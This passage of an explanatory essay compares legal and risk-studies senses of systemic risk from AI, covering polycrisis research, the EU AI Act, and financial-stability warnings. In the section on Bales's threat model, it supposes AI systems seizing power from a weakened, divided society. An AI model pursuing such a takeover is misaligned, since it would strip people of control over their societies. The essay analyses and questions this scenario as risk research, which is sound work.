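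The columnist Andreas Kluth objected that crises have always overlapped and that nobody needs a new word for this. Lawrence and colleagues agree that polycrises have happened before, including the oil shocks of the 1970s and the combined financial, food and energy troubles of 2008 and 2009. They think the present one is different because the world is more connected and because humans are destabilising the climate and ecosystems. Air freight, for example, grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, which supports the claim that crises can now spread faster and further. But the case for the concept doesn't depend on that claim, since an idea that explains both the 1970s and the 2020s may be more useful than one that fits only the present.

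Another critic, Farwa Sial, argued that talk of a polycrisis hides the capitalist interests at the root of the world's problems. Lawrence and colleagues reply that disputes over the word distract from the shared aim of understanding the crises, which doesn't really answer Sial. They give a better answer later in their paper, when they blame "neoliberal arrangements" for making the global economy more uniform, more tightly connected and more unequal. But they still treat the economic order as one part of a larger network of causes, so their answer would not satisfy someone who thinks it is the root cause.

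Crises can also dampen one another. A stock market crash might overload communication networks, and the outage might slow the panic selling. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it less important than loops in which each crisis worsens the other. They may be right about the most dangerous cases, but researchers who look mainly for reinforcing loops will tend to overestimate the total danger.

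### AI as one stress among many

AI is marginal in the core polycrisis texts. The text of the 2024 paper does not mention it. Liu and Renn mention it briefly, as one of several technologies whose failure could spread. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis* page, which introduces its research programme, opens with a list of global systemic risks that includes climate change, pandemics and political unrest, but not AI.

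AI has become more prominent in the Cascade Institute's lists of stresses. The institute's preliminary list, *Twelve global systemic stresses*, ends with the spread of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute described several effects, including job losses, cyberattacks, and accidents in automated critical systems, as "still nascent".

By September 2025 there were fourteen stresses, and the entry covered AI in general. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins judge that AI affects six of the nine global systems, as many as climate heating does and more than most other stresses. They place its origin in infrastructure, where firms and governments are automating services with systems that few people understand. From there it puts pressure on the other five:

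- **Economy:** AI displaces workers and increases inequality.
- **World order:** Competition between states over AI discourages caution.
- **Social order and governance:** AI makes misinformation and mass surveillance easier.
- **Energy:** Data centres, the buildings that house the computers, use large amounts of electricity.
- **Food:** Data centres also need water for cooling, which farmers may need too.

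The figure of six depends on what the authors count. They write that data centres' carbon emissions could more than double by 2030, yet they don't list climate among the systems that AI affects.

Calling AI a stress means it makes other systems easier to disrupt. *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* (Collins, 2026) explains in more detail how this could happen. Canadian banks and insurers run most of their AI on cloud services from a few American companies. Three of these, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control about two thirds of the global market. A long outage at one company could therefore disrupt several major banks at once, and Collins calls such shared exposure a hallmark of systemic risk. Backup generators can keep a data centre running for hours, but not for the days or weeks that a major power failure could last.

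Banks and pension funds also depend on AI as an investment. Seven large technology companies make up more than 30 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so even an investor who just tracks the index has a lot of money in AI. Collins points out that a crash could come even if AI succeeds. Railways and the internet transformed the economy, but many early investors lost money because profits came later than they expected.

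Collins then combines these risks in one scenario. A severe drought hits a region with many data centres, reducing the water available for cooling just as air conditioning strains the power grid. Operators cut back, and banks' AI services deteriorate. The drought also draws public attention to the data centres and how much water they use, and governments restrict new data centres. Investors lower their forecasts for the industry, share prices fall, and the losses spread through index funds to institutions far from the drought.

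In the 2024 model's terms, dependence on a few cloud companies is the stress, the drought is the trigger, and the rest is a domino effect. No AI model misbehaves in the scenario. The scenario is plausible, but Collins gives no probability for it, and the later steps depend on how governments and investors react. For example, a government might protect the data centres' water supply, or investors might treat the cuts as temporary.

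### AI harms as a polycrisis

In the Cascade Institute's work, AI is one of many causes of a polycrisis. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers whether AI's own harms could interact until they amount to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. This threshold is much higher than that of Lawrence and colleagues, whose polycrisis need not threaten civilisation.

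Bales, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system pursues its goals without limit. These assumptions rule out the best-known AI catastrophe scenarios. The argument has three parts.

First, AI will cause several kinds of harm. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power.

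Second, these harms will interact, so that their joint harm is much greater than the sum of the separate harms:

H(1, 2, …, n) ≫ H(1) + H(2) + … + H(n)

Here H(1) is the harm the first factor would cause alone, and the left side is the harm from all of them together. The combined harm is larger mainly because some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff. Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so they have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. Disinformation can also create a loop in which it damages the economy, people lose their jobs, and the alienated unemployed become more receptive to disinformation.

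Third, the combined harm could become existential in three ways. A small group could gain extreme and lasting power. People could hand over so many decisions to AI systems that nobody controls the overall direction of society. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier if society had already given them much of it and was too divided to respond.

The second part is the most convincing, because there are precedents. For example, at the peaks of the Covid-19 pandemic, British health services had little capacity left for anything else. The third part is much more speculative, as Bales acknowledges. It also fits awkwardly with the 2024 model, in which a crisis is a ball out of place. A dictatorship that lasts for centuries would be a deep basin in that model, so the polycrisis would only be what leads to the catastrophe.

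Some of the evidence for the first part has become stronger since Bales finished the paper in February 2025. Bales described language models' hacking abilities as rudimentary. Collins reports that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system. But defenders can also use such a model to find and repair flaws, and Bales deliberately sets aside the possibility that AI helps defence more than attack.

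Kasirzadeh, a co-author of the study by Hacker and colleagues, makes a related argument that distinguishes decisive existential risk, from an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative existential risk, in which harms build up over time. Bales's first two routes are closer to the accumulative kind. An AI takeover is closer to the decisive kind, but one that succeeds only because earlier harms had weakened society has features of both. Bales regards the two arguments as complementary. Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis and an openly speculative picture of the world in 2040, while Bales looks for general ways in which one harm makes another worse. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins cite her distinction in only one sentence of their entry on AI.

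Harms from AI could also dampen one another. A dramatic accident might lead governments to regulate AI carefully, which would reduce other harms. Bales accepts this but expects the damaging interactions to dominate in the worst scenarios, which are the paper's focus. Studying those scenarios is a reasonable way to look for dangers, just as engineers study how a space mission might fail. It cannot establish how likely the catastrophe is, because that depends on benefits and corrections that Bales leaves out.

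## Which dangers from AI does each sense catch, and which does it miss?

The legal sense applies most clearly when one very capable model could do great harm, and the risk-studies sense when failures spread through connections, even if every model involved is ordinary.

| | Legal sense | Risk-studies sense |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the risk | A general-purpose model with the most advanced capabilities | The connections between firms, networks and institutions |
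| How harm spreads | Down the value chain, from a model to the products that contain it | From one part of a system to others, and into other systems |
| Who must act | The model's provider, under the AI Office | Nobody in particular, except in fields such as banking that have their own supervisors |
| What counts as evidence | Training compute, benchmarks and tests of the model | Shared exposures, maps of dependencies, stress tests and past crises |

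Two invented cases illustrate the difference.

### A biological weapon

Suppose a new frontier model guides someone with little training through producing a dangerous virus, a task earlier models did little to help with. This clearly counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act. Every company that follows the Code of Practice must assess whether its model could help with biological weapons. The new model also increases that risk, so the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities.

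The value-chain condition fits an AI-assisted virus attack less well. The model's ability to help can spread to every product built on it, but the attacker needs only one of those products, and the virus then spreads through people. Whether the Act covers the danger also depends on which model helped the attacker. It probably doesn't cover a protein-design model such as ESM3.

Someone using the risk-studies sense would look mainly at what happens after the virus escapes, such as how soon hospitals fill up, whether food deliveries continue, and which other systems fail. This is useful for preparation, since spare hospital beds help in any epidemic. But if doctors contained the virus after ten deaths, the attack would be a terrible crime but not a systemic failure in this sense. Nothing in the definition identifies the developer as the one who should act, although the developer may be best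 placed to prevent the attack.

### A bank sell-off

Suppose ten banks each hold 10 billion euros of the same bonds. They use AI models from different companies, trained on similar data with well under 10^25 FLOP. Each model recommends selling a tenth of the bank's original holding whenever the price falls by 2 percent, and every billion euros of sales lowers the price by 0.3 percent.

If only one bank reacts to a fall in price, its sale lowers the price by another 0.3 percent and the selling stops. If all ten react, they sell 10 billion euros of bonds, the price drops by another 3 percent, and every model recommends selling again, even though none has malfunctioned.

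The risk-studies sense covers this easily, because it is the old problem of banks with similar holdings, plus a feedback loop. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), call the cause "model uniformity" and note that traditional stress tests, which track what banks owe one another, don't capture it well. The problem predates AI, since four companies already supply more than half of the market for financial risk-management systems. Cecchetti and colleagues think AI may make herding worse, but acknowledge that other researchers expect it to make markets more efficient.

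They also compare eleven features of current AI with five sources of financial systemic risk, such as shared exposures and heavy borrowing. Uniform models contribute to four of the five, and the difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five. These counts don't measure the size of the danger. "Flash crashes", in which high-speed trading made prices plunge, have so far done limited damage because prices recovered quickly.

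The legal sense largely misses the sell-off. The Commission could designate a model below the threshold because of its reach, but one of the criteria Carey lists is 10,000 registered business users, far more than ten banks. If the models only trade bonds, they aren't general-purpose models. Designation might not help anyway, because older models can herd as easily as new ones, so the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities. A provider that tested its own model would also learn nothing about what the other nine banks would do.

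The risk-studies sense explains the crash but doesn't establish how similar the banks' models should be allowed to be, or which bank should switch to a different one. If the similar models are also the best available, a regulator that required variety would push some banks towards worse models.

### The framework of Hacker and colleagues

Hacker and colleagues propose a test that draws on definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the science of complex systems. It has four criteria: the scale and scope of the harm, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether the harm may be irreversible, and whether complex connections let it spread unpredictably. They then describe four levels at which AI can cause such harm:

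- **Single model.** Many organisations depend on one model, so its biases affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.
- **Several models.** Separate models fail together, as in the bank sell-off.
- **Model and platform.** A platform spreads what a model produces. Their example is Grok, a chatbot that produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X.
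- **Model and institution.** An institution builds AI into important decisions. For example, police software that learns from biased records can direct officers to the same neighbourhoods again and again.

The biological weapon meets the criteria of scale and irreversibility, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels. The single-model level concerns models that many organisations have adopted, but an attacker needs access to only one copy.

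Hacker and colleagues apply their own test, as well as the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), to three kinds of harm. "Hallucinations" are false statements that an AI model presents as fact.

| Harm | Systemic under the DSA? | Under the AI Act? | Under their own test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Yes, explicitly | Yes, in their view | Yes |
| Hallucinations | Yes, on very large platforms and search engines | Doubtful | Generally yes |
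| Environmental harm | Arguably, through its effects on health and rights | Yes, in their view | Yes |

Their conclusion about discrimination under the AI Act is debatable. They find mixed evidence on whether more advanced models are more biased. Newer training methods reduce some explicit bias, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in some model families. They rely partly on the fact that more people use and trust the most advanced models. But the Act treats reach and capabilities as separate parts of its definition of systemic risk, so wide use alone shouldn't make a risk specific to advanced capabilities. Recital 110 gives them some support, since it describes systemic risks as increasing with both a model's reach and its capabilities.

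Hallucinations are harder to fit into the Act's definition of systemic risk because they become less frequent as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4, both now old models. A better model's mistakes may be more convincing and therefore more harmful, but they think this leaves only a "narrow road" to calling the risk systemic. Under their own test, hallucinations become systemic when they are common enough to damage trust in information generally, including evidence in court. ChatGPT falsely connected a Norwegian man to child murder, which harmed him seriously but is not a systemic risk if such errors are exceptional.

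Environmental harm fits the Act more easily, because larger models typically need more energy and water, and "reasoning" models use still more when they work through a problem. Training compute probably predicts a model's electricity use better than it predicts the model's danger.

All three harms pass Hacker and colleagues' proposed test, and it is hard to think of a large social harm that would fail it. The test excludes isolated errors but sets no minimum for any of its criteria. Renn and colleagues complain that Kaufman and Scott's definition fits almost anything, and the same complaint applies to this test, though less strongly.

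### Carey's objections

One of Carey's three objections to the Act's use of systemic risk is that it makes uncertainty permanent. The term "high-impact capabilities" changes meaning with every advance, and the Commission can revise the compute threshold only after models have changed. Carey compares this to EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Experts later questioned the rules because catching the larger fish weakened the breeding stock.

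But Carey accepts that vaguer rules also create uncertainty, because companies cannot anticipate what regulators will want. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, criticises the Act for treating systemic risk as a property of models and neglecting how people use them, but agrees that law requires some certainty. A compute threshold at least makes clear which companies must act, even if, as Hacker and colleagues argue, it shouldn't define the danger.

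Carey also objects that the Act lets the companies that create systemic risk decide much of what the term covers. Developers helped draft the Code of Practice, and they assess their own models. Carey expects them to prioritise risks they can measure over harm to fundamental rights. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, which summarises a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, raises a similar worry that a provider could admit a risk is significant but deny that it is systemic.

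Carey was writing about a draft of the Code. The final version addresses part of the objection through its four compulsory risks and Measure 2.1, which requires companies to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues doubt that the AI Office and providers will make much use of Measure 2.1, because the Code clearly focuses on the four compulsory risks.

The remaining objection is that the systemic-risk duties apply to a model's provider, but a model does nothing until someone builds it into an AI system, the finished product. Carey gives the example of a model below the threshold that becomes part of critical infrastructure. The Act's high-risk rules may cover some such systems, but not before December 2027.

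Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, find a related gap in incident reporting. The Act doesn't require providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk to report serious incidents to the authorities. It also doesn't require these providers and the companies building on their models to tell each other about incidents. Carey concedes that the obvious remedy, giving more duties to the companies building on these models, could overburden small firms and make the risks harder to manage consistently.

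### Regulators and scholars

Regulators don't all use one sense and scholars the other. The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) applies the financial concept of systemic risk to frontier AI models. These models can turn a newly discovered software flaw into a working attack within minutes or hours, which took human experts days or weeks. Software makers often have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. If models find many critical flaws at once, banks will have to leave some of them open or install fixes without enough testing, which could cause outages. Banks share software and suppliers, so many could fail together.

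*Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the ESRB's press release for the warning, reports that the board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The ESRB also expects AI to help defenders, but mostly over the next few years. This danger involves both senses, because the ability to attack comes from a few advanced models and the damage depends on the connections between banks.

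Some scholars also use the Act's definition. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) adopts it and notes that it differs from the one in finance. The paper reviews 86 documents, selected from 1,781, and identifies 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it. The categories range from loss of control and warfare to discrimination, environmental damage and harm to animals. The taxonomy records the risks described in the literature without judging how plausible they are. The search terms included "existential risk" and "societal impact", so the breadth of the list partly reflects a decision to count large-scale harms of any kind. Kasirzadeh co-wrote both this taxonomy and the paper with Hacker that criticises the Act's definition.

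The 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, discussed a different set of systemic risks, ranging from labour-market effects to privacy and environmental harm, according to *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). The Code includes none of these among the four risks that companies must always assess, although Bengio helped lead the drafting of its safety chapter.

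The AI Act also partly uses the risk-studies sense. Recital 110 lists the risk that one event sets off "a chain reaction" affecting an entire city or field of activity.

### From concept to duties

Palumbo distinguishes risks that come from a system, such as a large platform, from risks to a system, such as public debate, and reads EU law as covering both. A duty to prevent risks to a system is hard to write because a company must know what the system is and how it could fail. Researchers have no unified theory of systemic risk for society as a whole. Fundamental rights are especially difficult because they protect individuals, and it is unclear when harm to many individuals becomes harm to a system. Hacker and colleagues also point out that lawyers, engineers and social scientists can model the same risk in incompatible ways, with no agreed method for choosing between them.

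Such duties are possible in finance, a narrower field where supervisors know which firms belong to the system and can measure their debts and capital. The EU's regulation on digital operational resilience already requires financial institutions to manage the risks of their computer systems, including cyberattacks. After recent advances in AI, the European Central Bank asked the largest banks it supervises for action plans by 31 October 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies fully from December 2027, will require makers of software and hardware to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life.

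These laws cover cyberattacks and outages that spread between banks better than the AI Act does. They may not cover the bank sell-off, in which every computer works as intended. Cecchetti and colleagues think current rules, including the AI Act, focus on protecting individuals and sheltering firms from legal liability, and "may not go far enough in addressing systemic risk".

### Proposals for reform

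Hacker and colleagues would separate the definition of systemic risk from the list of models with extra duties. They would also remove the requirement of an impact on the EU market. Until lawmakers remove it, guidelines or a new recital should, in their view, make clear that the impact need not be purely economic.

They also want a joint assessment under the AI Act and the DSA when a very large platform or search engine contains an AI model. A company that meets its DSA duties now generally counts as meeting the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant new risks appear. Under the proposal, it would have to examine how the AI and the platform change each other's risks, and whether combining them creates new ones. This could help with false AI answers in search results but would do nothing about the bank sell-off.

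Khutsishvili recommends "anticipatory governance", in which regulators treat their categories as provisional and review them regularly. Finland has tried this approach in budgeting and in designing regulation. The approach would make outdated definitions easier to replace, but companies would be less certain about their future duties.

Meyers and colleagues want the AI Office to reconsider the compute thresholds. They also want the industry to set up a shared incident-reporting system with standard forms and protection for trade secrets. Amazon and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in these rules, were among the project's supporters.

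Incident reporting also did well in a survey by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, who asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers could take. Between 70 and 91 percent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. For independent audits before release, the range was 62 to 87 percent. Only about 8 percent of the experts came from industry, and the survey assumed competent regulators and good execution. Because it covered only developers' measures, it doesn't show whether action by banks, hospitals or power companies would work better.

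The ESRB wants the EU and its member states to have timely access to new frontier models, most of which come from companies outside the EU, so that defenders can prepare. Wider access would also create more opportunities for leaks and theft, which the ESRB lists among the ways attackers could obtain such models.

For finance, Cecchetti and colleagues propose adjusting capital and liquidity requirements, strengthening the circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too fast, labelling financial products that use AI, and giving supervisors more staff and better technology. They also want AI providers and users to bear an appropriate share of the risk. In the bank sell-off, a pause after the first 3 percent fall would give the ten banks time to check whether the bonds had really lost value. Banks with more capital would also be under less pressure to sell. Neither measure requires a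 regulator to decide whether any of the ten models carries systemic risk.
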